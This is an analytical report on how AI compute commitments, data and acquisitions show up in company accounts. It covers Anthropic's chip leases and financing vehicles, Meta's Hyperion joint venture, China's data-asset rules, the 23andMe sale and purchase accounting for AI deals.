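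| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom-related leases | About 161.2 | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
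| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | To 2029 | Largely, with 90 days' notice |

The four firm commitments come to about $437 billion. By contrast, Kahn's count of $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX appears to include the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX alongside the minimums that Anthropic must pay.

Under its original contract with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over the full term. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the firm obligation at any moment is closer to $3.75 billion. The short notice period lowers Anthropic's financial risk but also makes its access to the chips less secure, because SpaceX can give notice too.

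Smaller suppliers account for tens of billions of dollars more. Anthropic agreed to pay the cloud start-up Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*.

### When a contract reaches the balance sheet

Accountants record these contracts based on what has been delivered, regardless of how much has been promised. A developer that buys a cloud service records the cost as an expense as it receives the service. Until then, a commitment to buy a minimum amount appears only in the notes. A lease also stays in the notes until it begins, when the owner makes the building or chips available. The developer then records a liability for the rent it owes and a matching asset for its right to use the property.

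The argument for waiting to record these contracts is that neither side has yet carried out its part. The developer's duty to pay comes with a right to receive capacity of roughly equal value, so recording both would enlarge the balance sheet without changing equity. This is reasonable while the capacity is worth its price. If the price of compute halved, a developer with a ten-year contract at a fixed price would owe far more than the capacity was worth. International standards require the developer to record a loss once the unavoidable cost of the contract exceeds its expected benefit. American rules require this in fewer cases.

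Suppose a developer signs a lease in January 2026 for chips that will arrive in January 2028. It will pay $10 billion at the end of each year for five years. On signing it records nothing, and for two years a reader can find the $50 billion only in the notes. When the chips arrive, the developer discounts the payments, because money due later is worth less today. At 6 percent a year, the calculation is:

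10/1.06 + 10/1.06² + 10/1.06³ + 10/1.06⁴ + 10/1.06⁵ = 42.1

The developer therefore records an asset and a debt of about $42.1 billion each.

| $ billion | Opening debt | Interest | Payment | Closing debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 42.1 | 2.5 | 10 | 34.7 |
| 2029 | 34.7 | 2.1 | 10 | 26.7 |
| 2030 | 26.7 | 1.6 | 10 | 18.3 |
| 2031 | 18.3 | 1.1 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 2032 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |

If the developer had bought the same capacity as a cloud service, it would have paid the same $50 billion and never recorded the $42.1 billion.

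Even after a lease begins, the recorded debt generally excludes payments that vary with use. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, and Anthropic has agreed to pay the fuel costs without a cap, according to Global Data Center Hub. Certain power and data-centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years. If gas prices double in 2035, the extra cost will probably appear in Anthropic's accounts only as the company incurs it.

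### One set of chips, two possible balance sheets

A contract counts as a lease if it gives the customer control over an identified asset for a period of time. Control means that the customer receives substantially all the benefits of using the asset and has the right to direct how and for what purpose it is used. An asset isn't identified if the supplier can in practice swap it for another throughout the contract and would gain from doing so.

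A developer might use 100,000 of a cloud company's chips around the clock. If the contract promises a certain amount of computing power, which the cloud company can supply from any of several data centres, the developer is buying a service, and the chips appear only on the cloud company's balance sheet. If the contract instead reserves particular racks in a named building and the developer decides what they run, it is probably a lease, which the developer records as an asset and a debt.

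The cloud company may also keep recording the chips, since it still owns them. If the lease passes most of the chips' value to the developer, the cloud company instead records a claim to future rent. Adding the two companies' assets together would therefore count the chips twice, or count both the chips and the rent owed for them.

The developer can train the same model under either contract, but a clause about who may move a workload between buildings could determine whether tens of billions of dollars of compute appear in its accounts. Recorded assets are therefore a poor guide to which developer has more chips.

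Anthropic is moving towards arrangements that are more likely to count as leases. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that partners run for it. It expects the programme to account for a growing share of its compute spending. More of its capacity should then appear on the balance sheet, so a later rise in its recorded assets may partly reflect the change in contract type.

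### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The lease rules determine what a user records, while separate rules determine who records the loans that financed the property. Those separate rules matter because lenders increasingly lend to a company created for a single project, known as a special-purpose vehicle.

The newsletter analysis *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from Cape Fear Advisors, explains the American test for vehicles of this kind. A party must consolidate the vehicle, even if it owns no shares in it, when it both directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance and bears its losses or receives its benefits. Other parties disclose only their own interests.

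Meta is building a data centre called Hyperion in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture for the project, with 80 percent owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20 percent by Meta. The venture covers about $27 billion of buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion in cash. A Blue Owl affiliate raised most of the money by selling bonds, and the investment manager Pimco was the largest buyer.

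Meta will lease the whole site under agreements with initial terms of four years and options to renew. Lenders would not normally finance a purpose-built campus for decades when the tenant has committed to only four years, so Meta also guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap.

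Meta shares in the venture's losses and benefits, but says it does not consolidate the venture because it does not direct the activities that matter most. Jonathan Weil disputed this in the *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Meets Aggressive Accounting at Meta's Gigantic New Data Center* (2025). Meta manages the construction, will help run the property and is the only tenant, which makes its claim that it lacks this power look strained. Meta's best argument is that the venture's performance depends mainly on what happens if Meta leaves. Blue Owl would then have to find another tenant or a buyer, but Meta's guarantee would also apply.

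The short lease also affects how much debt Meta records, because a company includes renewal periods in its lease debt only if it is reasonably certain to renew. If the rent were $2.5 billion a year, then at a 6 percent discount rate a four-year lease would create a debt of $8.7 billion, and a twenty-year lease one of $28.7 billion. Meta can start by recording the smaller amount even if it ends up staying for twenty years.

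In its report on the 2025 accounts, Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted the decision not to consolidate but listed it as a critical audit matter, the label auditors use for questions that require especially difficult judgement. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating, so it evidently regarded the risk as close to that of lending to Meta.

### The vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic

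Anthropic's best-documented vehicle owns chips instead of buildings. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs with Broadcom. Quartz (2026) reports that a unit of the investment firm Apollo set up the vehicle, which buys the chips with debt and a little equity, then leases them to Anthropic.

| | Hyperion | AI XPV Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Buildings, power and cooling | More than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems |
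| Owner | Venture owned by Blue Owl funds and Meta | The vehicle |
| Borrower | A Blue Owl affiliate | The vehicle |
| Guarantor | Meta | Broadcom |
| User | Meta | Anthropic |
| Does the user consolidate it? | No | Apparently not |

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the deal's financing. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt, which the vehicle draws in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

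The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid last. It pays 8.5 percent interest, while the largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent. On $24 billion, that difference is worth $660 million a year. Epoch AI points out that this figure overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the lower-interest debt is also repaid first.

Anthropic's case for not consolidating looks stronger than Meta's. It has no reported ownership stake in the vehicle and does not guarantee the loans. Apollo holds the equity that takes the first losses, and Broadcom has important rights after a default. Anthropic decides what the chips compute, but a company can do that with leased equipment without controlling the lessor. The prospectus also points towards non-consolidation, because it lists Broadcom-related equipment leases as obligations. If Anthropic consolidated the company that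 leased it the chips, the rent between them would cancel out, and the chips and loans would appear in its accounts instead.

Although Anthropic is separate from the vehicle, it has to record on its balance sheet the lease for each batch of racks as that batch becomes available. The vehicle's loans stay off the balance sheet, as does any value the chips retain after five years.

In a newer arrangement, Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 9 percent interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion for rent, it would owe about $1.54 billion after five years. Each rent payment made with the loan would reduce its lease debt but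 increase its borrowing by the same amount.

The buildings for Anthropic's chips depend on another set of companies. Epoch AI found about $15.2 billion of debt for five data-centre sites totalling 1.43 gigawatts. Project companies own the sites and rent them to the data-centre operator Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google supports the rent if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can take over the lease after a default.

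That right matters for concentration because a supplier could end up with scarce compute just when one of the few firms able to use it had failed. If a developer ran out of money, its creditors would normally compete for whatever it owned. Under these contracts, Broadcom could take over a lease on chips and Google could take over at least one building. Broadcom has published the most it might have to pay under its guarantee, but readers could not infer this possible shift in control of compute from any dollar figure for the guarantee.

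### Who finds the financing opaque

In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made stress in one area more likely to spread. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

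Epoch AI views the structure more favourably, because when a single company holds one lease, one set of racks and one group of loans, lenders can see what they are lending against and Broadcom knows when it has to pay. Both views can be right, since the parties to the contract know where the risk lies, while an outsider must look through several companies' reports to find out. The bank was also concerned with financial stability. Even fully transparent loans could still put most of the world's AI chips under the control of four or five firms.

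Anthropic's auditor has not yet named the company's critical audit matters. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that American auditors first do this in a company's first annual report after listing, not in the prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors expects leases and the chip vehicle to be among the hardest questions.

The cloud companies that supply Anthropic also have large leases that have not yet begun. Sean reports that Amazon had $165 billion of these at the end of September 2026. Oracle disclosed $248 billion in its quarterly report for November 2025, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. Anthropic's $321.4 billion in June was almost twice Amazon's September figure, although Amazon also owns a huge number of data centres and Anthropic owns very little. Amazon would rank far ahead of the other two by property and equipment, but Anthropic would rank first by leases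 not yet begun. Neither ranking would show how many chips each company can use today.

### Reading Anthropic through its suppliers

Until October 2026, outsiders could not look up even the dollar totals, because Anthropic was private and published no accounts. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 American securities filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July, none filed by Anthropic itself. Most came from investment funds that held its shares, but a few described its compute.

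SpaceX's prospectus gave the monthly payment of $1.25 billion. The data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed that it would lease about 401 megawatts in Kentucky to Anthropic for 20 years. Broadcom reported that it would supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, on top of 1 gigawatt arriving in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

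The biggest suppliers often disclosed the least. A company only has to disclose what matters to its own investors, so a large company can include in its totals a contract that a small one would have to disclose separately. Google included its share of Anthropic's business in a cloud backlog of $462.3 billion without naming customers. Broadcom named Anthropic when it announced the compute but wrote only "a customer" when it reported its $29 billion guarantee. The cloud company CoreWeave issued a press release about a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of the deal in CoreWeave's securities filings.

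Analysts still reconstructed many of these commitments. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* listed the SpaceX contract, the chip-leasing vehicle and a pledge to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon, all from other parties' disclosures. The total in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* was within about $1 billion of the total in the confidential draft, although the two may not cover the same contracts. 22V Research (2026) estimated that Nvidia's share of the chips Anthropic uses would peak in 2027 and that Broadcom's would rise to more than 70 percent by the end of the decade.

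These efforts weaken the claim that accounting rules hid Anthropic's compute. Specialists with enough time could see that it was reserving capacity on a huge scale. But they could not reliably tell which commitments were firm, and their method depended on suppliers that happened to be publicly listed and to name their customers. They could learn less from Anthropic's own customers, since few had reason to report what they spent on Claude.

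### How far the notes solve the problem

Defenders of the rules can fairly reply that the commitments are now public. Anthropic discloses the minimum payments it has committed to make to its largest cloud suppliers, when it can cancel, and how much of the total is due in each period. A note with these details is more useful than a single debt figure on the balance sheet, and it avoids treating an unfinished data centre as though Anthropic already had it.

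For an investor reading the whole prospectus, I-beams and all, the reply would be enough.

It is weaker for an official who compares firms by total assets, because that total excludes amounts in the notes. It also fails for a private developer that publishes no accounts. And several experienced readers of the same October prospectus arrived at totals between $542 billion and $800 billion, so the contracts were hard to add up even after they were published.

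Anthropic may also be unable to pay. Kahn notes that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while much of its compute bill is fixed. Broadcom said in April that Anthropic's use of the promised capacity depended on its "continued commercial success". A large commitment is therefore evidence of future power only if revenue keeps growing.

Dollar totals are also a poor measure of physical capacity. Nscale's contract costs about $16.3 million per megawatt per year. TeraWulf's lease, which Cape Fear Advisors put at about $19 billion over 20 years, costs about $2.4 million per megawatt per year. The sevenfold gap probably exists because Nscale supplies working computers, while TeraWulf supplies a building with power, which 22V Research prices at about $2 million per megawatt. Anthropic still has to put chips in the TeraWulf building. Converting both contracts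 into chips at the same price would therefore give a badly wrong count for at least one of them.

The totals also don't show exactly when the capacity will arrive. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Payment schedules give a rough idea of when capacity should arrive, but builders can be late, and Sean reports that Microsoft has already warned of delays to some of the chips it rents from others. The totals don't give the number or type of chips in each delivery either. Some of the buildings will outlast several generations of hardware, which Anthropic has not yet chosen.

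The totals do not separate training from serving customers either, and a developer can move many chips between the two. To judge how large Anthropic's next training run might be, a rival would need to know how much compute Anthropic could use at once, and for how long.

Long-term commitments can understate how much compute a developer has now. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts made up about half of its compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026. They supplied less than half of its capacity, but they would be a far smaller share of a total that runs to 2045.

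## Data on the balance sheet: China's rules and the sale of 23andMe

Unlike a compute contract, most company data has no stated price, because it is a by-product of other work, such as connecting phone calls or running buses. China is the best place to see what happens when a government encourages companies to put such data on their balance sheets anyway. The Chinese Ministry of Finance published its *Interim Provisions on Accounting Treatment of Enterprise Data Resources* in August 2023, and they took effect on 1 January 2024.

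### Inventory, intangible asset or neither

The provisions were meant to settle doubts about whether data can be an asset and, if so, which kind. They did not create a new kind of asset. A ministry official said they leave the existing tests and measurement rules unchanged, according to Huanqiu's *The Road to Turning Data into Assets*.

Under China's rules, data that a company uses itself is an intangible asset if it meets conditions that closely follow IAS 38. Data that a company holds for sale in its ordinary business is inventory, like unsold cars at a dealer. *Tracking Report on Data Assets in Chinese Companies' Accounts* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Speechocean, which sells recordings and other material for training AI, had 14 million yuan of data inventory at the end of 2024. Data that fits neither category stays off the balance sheet, though the company can still sell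 it and record the revenue.

When a company buys data for its own use, it records the purchase price, taxes and preparation costs as part of the asset's value. Preparation includes removing personal details, cleaning and labelling. The company also counts fees for verifying rights, assessing quality, registering the data and keeping it secure. For data it develops in-house, it can count only development spending that meets the conditions for capitalisation. It cannot capitalise anything it expensed before 2024.

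Suppose a bus company spent 40 million yuan recording passengers' journeys before 2024 and charged all of it to profit. In 2024 it spends 3 million yuan turning the records into a route-planning dataset, and this spending qualifies to be recorded as an asset of 3 million yuan. If a carmaker then pays 50 million yuan for a copy, it can record an asset of 50 million yuan. The bus company records 50 million yuan of revenue and still has the data, which stays on its balance sheet at 3 million yuan less amortisation.

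The provisions don't let the bus company write its asset up to 50 million yuan. It can only write data down, for instance if inventory would sell for less than it cost. According to *134 Companies Put 3.86 Billion Yuan of Data on Their Books* (Guo and Jiang, 2026), the ministry and three other bodies told companies late in 2025 that cost was the only permitted basis for recording data. Their statement suggests some companies had hoped for a more generous rule.

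A company that records significant amounts of data must show them on separate lines under inventory, intangible assets and unfinished development. In the notes, it must separate data it bought from data it developed, and give useful lives, write-downs and the carrying amount of any data pledged to lenders. If an appraisal significantly affects the accounts, the company must explain the method and assumptions behind it. The company can choose whether to disclose the type, scale, source, ownership and quality of the raw data, although those details would be the most useful for studying competition.

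### What Chinese companies recorded

About 100 of China's 5,400 listed companies recorded data assets for 2024, according to two studies that IASB staff reviewed. Tu and colleagues, who work with the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, name 100 companies. Those companies recorded data assets totaling 2.16 billion yuan (roughly $300 million), and three state-controlled telecoms companies accounted for 63 percent of the total. The median company recorded 3.7 million yuan (about half a million dollars).

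According to the IASB staff paper, data makes up an average of 1 to 2 percent of these companies' total assets. That looks too high, because only six companies in the list by Tu and colleagues exceed 1 percent, and the simple average is about 0.2 percent.

Guo and Jiang found 134 companies that reported a total of 3.86 billion yuan of data in their 2025 annual reports, 76 percent more by value than a year earlier. Those companies were only 2.4 percent of the 5,517 that had filed accounts by the end of April, according to the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Accounting Supervision Report on 2025 Annual Reports* (2026). Five companies held about two thirds of the data recorded as intangible assets.

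| Data intangibles, million yuan | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 560 | 1,105 |
| iFlytek | 62 | 315 |
| China Unicom | 167 | 310 |
| China Telecom | 0 | 209 |
| Tongfang | 93 | 160 |

iFlytek, which develops speech software and large language models, is the only AI developer among the five that is not a telecoms company. The academic Ouyang Rihui told Guo and Jiang that its figure came mainly from buying high-quality training data. China Telecom had built a training dataset of more than 9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, yet at the end of 2024 it had no data intangible at all, only 371 million yuan of unfinished development.

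The 2024 list leaves out the best-known Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. None of them had its main shares listed on a mainland exchange, so their absence does not show how much data they held. Anyone using the list to identify China's leaders in data would instead find phone companies, a journal database and a seller of commodity prices.

The recorded amounts also change for reasons unrelated to the data. China Mobile recorded 96 million yuan in September 2024 and 616 million yuan in December, including unfinished development. Its store of more than 2,000 petabytes cannot plausibly have grown sixfold in a quarter. The amount rose because the company put more spending on the balance-sheet lines for data.

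#### Goodwill, paper books and a vanishing loss

About a quarter of the companies that recorded data intangibles for 2024 later changed the amount, according to the IASB staff paper. Some of those changes may have been routine, but companies also made clear mistakes. Tu and colleagues excluded two companies from their count. Shanshan, which makes battery materials, appeared to have entered 828 million yuan of goodwill on the line for data, an entry that alone would have raised the national total by 38 percent. The publisher Dook had labelled its entire inventory as data, though it consisted mainly of paper books.

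For small companies, recording data as an asset can turn a loss into a profit. Kaipuyun, which monitors government websites for errors and leaks, reported a profit of 15.4 million yuan in 2024 and recorded 21.7 million yuan of data as an asset. Tu and colleagues estimate that if it had expensed that spending, it would have made a loss, with a profit margin of minus 1 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

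For most companies on the list, the effect on profit was negligible. Tu and colleagues nevertheless multiplied each company's data assets by its ratio of market value to book value, and estimated that recording data added a theoretical 5 billion yuan to the market value of 94 companies. This estimate is hard to believe, because the companies already owned the data, and investors who knew about it had no reason to pay more just because its cost had moved from one financial statement to another.

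### Parking records as collateral

Local governments have adopted the practice more readily than listed companies have. By March 2025, Tu and colleagues had found 330 unlisted organisations that had publicly reported recording data on their balance sheets, of which 275 were companies owned by local governments. Ninety-four of those were local financing companies, which governments set up to borrow for public works such as roads, or their affiliates. Transport was the largest category of data, and "parking" was the most common word in local state companies' descriptions of their data.

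The 330 companies had raised 1.42 billion yuan against their data, mostly by obtaining bank credit or contributing data as capital. Local state companies received 90 percent of the money. According to Tu and colleagues, local owners promote recording data on the balance sheet partly to make the asset structure look better, improve management and advance digital transformation.

Under the Chinese Ministry of Finance's *Pilot Plan for Whole-Process Data Asset Management*, 16 local finance departments and six central state companies are testing ways to register, license and trade data in 2025 and 2026. China Mobile is one of the six, and its intangible data assets almost doubled in the pilot's first year. *Observations on the Final Year of the Data Asset Pilot* (Wang and Tian, 2026) reports that Beijing's programme links registration, appraisal, recording, trading and borrowing in a single chain.

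A city could therefore own the company that borrows and also promote the platform that certifies that company's data asset. More than half of the 330 registered their data with a platform in their own province, and the National Data Administration has proposed making registration a precondition for showing that a company controls its data. Chen Haochuan of the rating agency Far East Credit warned Guo and Jiang that lax standards could inflate financial companies' assets. That risk seems greater for an indebted city than for a bank.

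So far the sums, about 4.3 million yuan for each organisation, are too small to hide much debt. Banks also seem to have relied on more than the data. Guo and Jiang report that in February 2026 China approved its first security backed purely by data. Earlier ones had relied on debts owed to the issuer or on the issuer's own credit.

### Why cost is hard to pin down

In an IASB survey, 73 percent of the investors and other users who responded said that financial statements give too little information about data. But the companies that IASB staff consulted struggled to say what they would record. A shop, for example, records each sale because it has to take payment. Keeping the record costs almost nothing extra, so a company that wanted to capitalise its sales data might find almost nothing to capitalise. One person suggested using fair value for this reason.

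Updating a dataset causes a different problem. A map company might pay 10 million yuan for a road survey and then correct a tenth of it every year. As with updates to a model, the company has to decide whether each correction is maintenance or a new asset. If it records a new asset, it must also decide how much of the old survey to remove from its books. A few people told the staff that companies had assumed a continually corrected dataset had an indefinite life and later found this to be wrong. Most Chinese companies that disclose a life for their data have settled on three to five years.

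The same survey could also guide delivery vans, sell advertising and train a driving model. Its useful life might be one year for the driving model and ten years for advertising. Companies asked the staff whether the asset is the whole dataset or its parts, and what happens to it when it is used as an input to an AI system.

Rights are the hardest of these difficulties to resolve. People consulted in China and a few companies in Europe said it is sometimes unclear who holds the rights to data, particularly when the data is publicly available. IASB staff regard this as mostly a matter for property and privacy law, which the board has no power to settle. But a company that cannot show that it controls data still cannot record it as an asset.

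### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic-testing company 23andMe is a rare example of a company putting a large database up for auction after never recording it on its balance sheet. Customers mailed in a saliva sample, paid for a report on their ancestry and health, and could agree to let researchers use their data. The company had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

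At the end of 2024, 23andMe reported total assets of $277 million, including about $79 million in cash. That total included no amount for the genetic database it had built. The company had expensed the cost of collecting the data over the years, as testing kits and research. The intangible assets it recorded came mainly from its 2021 purchase of Lemonaid Health, an online medical service.

The drug company Regeneron won the first auction in May 2025 with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, had offered $146 million. The court allowed a final round in June, and TTAM won with $305 million. The sale closed in July.

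TTAM more than doubled its offer within weeks, while the database stayed much the same or shrank slightly. About 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data after the bankruptcy filing. Part of the change in price arose because the bids covered different assets. Regeneron's bid included the testing service, the research business and the stored samples but not Lemonaid, which was part of TTAM's winning bid.

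The buyer, TTAM, also had to accept limits on what it could do with the data. More than two dozen states went to court to stop 23andMe selling genetic data without each customer's consent, and TTAM promised to keep honouring the existing privacy policies, including the right to delete. Customers' right to withdraw their data makes a database worth less than one with the same contents on the day of the sale but no such right.

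#### How much of the price was for data

TTAM paid $305 million, or about $20 for each of 23andMe's 15 million customers, but that price covered the brand, a working testing service, research contracts, physical samples and Lemonaid as well as the data.

The price can't be cleanly divided between the parts because they are worth more together. Suppose the database alone would have sold for $150 million and everything else alone for $30 million. The total price was $305 million, which is $125 million more than the two would have brought separately. The data accounts for $150 million of the price if it is counted first and $275 million if it is counted last. Both figures are consistent with the facts, so an accountant who has to divide the price after a takeover must choose how to allocate the extra $125 million.

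### Three ways to value one database

Appraisers usually value data by its cost, by the price of similar data, or by the income it should bring in. These methods give very different values for 23andMe's data.

Cost can mean what the owner spent or what a replacement would cost. If each kit cost $60 to make and analyse and sold for $100, customers more than covered the cost of the tests, so 23andMe's net cost for the data was arguably negative. A newcomer would need to test 15 million people to rebuild the database. At $60 each, that would cost $900 million, almost three times the price paid for 23andMe. The newcomer would also have to persuade people to take part, and many of those most interested in their ancestry have already bought a test.

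Laura Veldkamp, an economist at Columbia University, describes the first problem in *Valuing Data as an Asset* (2023). Companies often barter for data, giving customers a cheaper or free service in exchange for information about them. The discount is part of the cost of the data, but it appears in the accounts only as lower revenue. A free search engine may give up a lot of revenue to get its search logs without recording any of it as a cost.

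Valuing data from comparable sales avoids having to estimate its cost, but few databases are alike and most contracts are private. In 2023 the drug company GSK agreed to pay 23andMe $20 million for one year of non-exclusive access to its data. If GSK renewed every year for ten years, the payments would be worth about $123 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent. A second such customer would double that figure, but if the only customer left after one year, it would be less than $20 million. Although the licence fee is a real price, most of the $123 million comes from assuming that GSK renews.

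An income valuation estimates how much more profit the holder will earn with the data than without it, then discounts that extra profit to its present value. This is closest to what a buyer wants to know, but the result differs for each buyer.

Veldkamp explains why with models that treat data as information that improves forecasts. In a simple version, a firm's loss from bad forecasts equals its stake multiplied by the variance of its forecast error. New data adds to the firm's precision, which is one divided by that variance. If a firm with a precision of 1 buys data that adds 3, its precision rises to 4 and its variance falls from 1 to 1/4. With a $1 billion stake, its loss drops from $1 billion to $250 million, so the data is worth $750 million to it.

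| Buyer | Stake | Precision before | Precision after | Value of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm with little data | $1 billion | 1 | 4 | $750 million |
| Large firm with similar data | $1 billion | 4 | 7 | $107 million |
| Small firm with little data | $100 million | 1 | 4 | $75 million |

The large firm with similar data gains little because its forecasts are already good, and the small firm gains little because it has less at stake in its forecasts. *Valuing Financial Data*, by Farboodi, Singal, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, found the same kind of spread among investors, who would value the same financial data very differently depending partly on their wealth and how they trade.

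Regeneron develops drugs, so a better guess about which gene causes a disease could be worth a great deal to it. But it had already collected genetic data from nearly three million people, so it would already have known some of what it could learn from 23andMe's data. TTAM had no drug programme of that size, and as a non-profit it may have valued keeping the project going in a way that no income forecast would capture.

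The model leaves out rivalry. A firm that already has similar data might bid far more than $107 million to keep a competitor from getting it. A high price can then reflect the profit the firm expects from keeping others out. A competition authority would want to know this but could not tell from the price alone.

### Reddit's licences

An owner can also earn money from data without selling it. Reddit, a discussion site, disclosed in its 2024 listing prospectus that it had signed data licences in January worth $203 million in total over two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of revenue from them in 2024. Reuters reported that one of the deals, with Google, was worth about $60 million a year. Reddit announced another deal, with OpenAI, in May 2024.

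Reddit's users wrote the posts without pay, so the company would have had little cost to record even under a more generous rule. Its balance sheet showed no asset for the archive before or after the deals. Reddit recorded the licences as revenue year by year, and separately recorded any payments that were due or had been received early.

The $203 million is a firmer figure than any appraisal, but it is the price of access for a limited time. Reddit kept the posts and could license them again, so the archive could be worth much more. It could also be worth less, because anyone with a browser can read most of the posts. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had taken its content without permission, which Anthropic disputed. If courts let AI developers train on public posts without paying, a licence would be worth only the convenience and fresh material that came with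 it, even though the archive would be just as useful for training a model.

Outsiders can therefore learn from a licence that a developer has access to some data, and sometimes for how long, but not whether a competitor without a licence is at a disadvantage. That depends on whether the deal is exclusive and whether other text would work as well.

### Ranking companies by what their data cost

If every country adopted China's rules, the companies with the largest recorded data assets would mostly be those that had bought data or recently paid to clean and label it. A company with decades of search logs, collected as a by-product and expensed long ago, could rank below a start-up that had just signed a data licence. China Unicom's data services generated more than 6.4 billion yuan in revenue in 2024, but the company recorded 379 million yuan of data assets, including unfinished development.

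Recording the cost of data would have some use, because a sharp rise in bought training data, like iFlytek's, shows that a developer is spending to catch up or pull ahead. But, as with training costs, a figure for yearly spending would show the same thing. Spending is also a poor guide to advantage when the leader got its data free.

Wu (2025), in *Data*, describes a long dispute over whether missing intangibles have made accounts less useful. Some researchers found that profits and book values explain share prices less well than they used to. Barth and colleagues looked at a wider range of items in the accounts and found no overall decline. Their result is somewhat reassuring for investors, who can piece together a company's prospects from many figures. It is less useful for identifying which firms hold a particular kind of data, because a share price combines everything into one number.

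For that purpose, the voluntary part of China's provisions is more promising than the compulsory part. If a hospital group recorded its patient scans at 2 million yuan, a rival AI developer would learn far less from that figure than from a note stating that the group holds ten million scans, has permission to train models on them and has promised one company exclusive access until 2030.

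## Built or bought: Nvidia's Groq deal and SpaceX's purchase of xAI

A takeover can put model weights or a database on a balance sheet for the first time, but how much the buyer records depends partly on its relationship with the seller. Nvidia recorded almost $17 billion of new assets after its December 2025 deal with the chip designer Groq. Less than six weeks later, SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI for $250 billion and recorded no new intangible assets or goodwill.

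### How a buyer divides the price

A buyer first decides whether it has bought a business or a set of assets. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company checks whether substantially all of the fair value lies in one identifiable asset or a group of similar ones. If so, it has made an asset purchase and records no goodwill. A business normally includes people and working processes, and its buyer uses purchase accounting.

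Under purchase accounting, the buyer adds up the price, including anything it still owes, subtracts the fair value of the identifiable assets, net of debts, and records the remainder as goodwill. It records fees for bankers and lawyers as a separate expense.

Suppose a company buys a model developer for $10 billion. Ignoring tax, the two sets of accounts might look like this:

| $ billion | Developer's accounts before the sale | Buyer's accounts after it |
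|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chips and equipment | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Model weights | 0 | 2.0 |
| Data | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Customer contracts and brand | 0 | 0.8 |
| Workforce | 0 | 0 |
| Debts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Goodwill | 0 | 6.0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 10.0 |

When a company buys a business, it records no separate value for the workforce, even if it mainly wanted the researchers. Staff fail the control test here too, so whatever the buyer paid for their skills goes into goodwill. But American rules let a company record a workforce separately when it buys assets instead of a business. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) lists an "acquired workforce" of $9 million with a two-year life, which probably came from such a purchase.

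The buyer could defend several figures for the weights. If it expects them to bring in an extra $1.1 billion after one year and $1.21 billion after two, each amount is worth $1 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent. Together they make up the $2 billion in the table. A third good year could add another $1 billion. But if anyone could now train an equivalent model for $700 million, an appraiser using the cost of recreating it would value the weights at that amount, and goodwill would rise to $7.3 billion.

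This choice affects later profits because a listed American company amortises the weights it buys but not goodwill. It tests goodwill for impairment at least once a year and writes it down if the part of the business that holds it is worth less than that part's recorded amount. With a two-year life, weights recorded at $2 billion add $1 billion a year in amortisation, while weights recorded at $700 million add $350 million. Managers who want higher profits therefore have a reason to favour goodwill. They also have up to a year to revise their estimates, and each revision changes goodwill by the same amount in the opposite direction.

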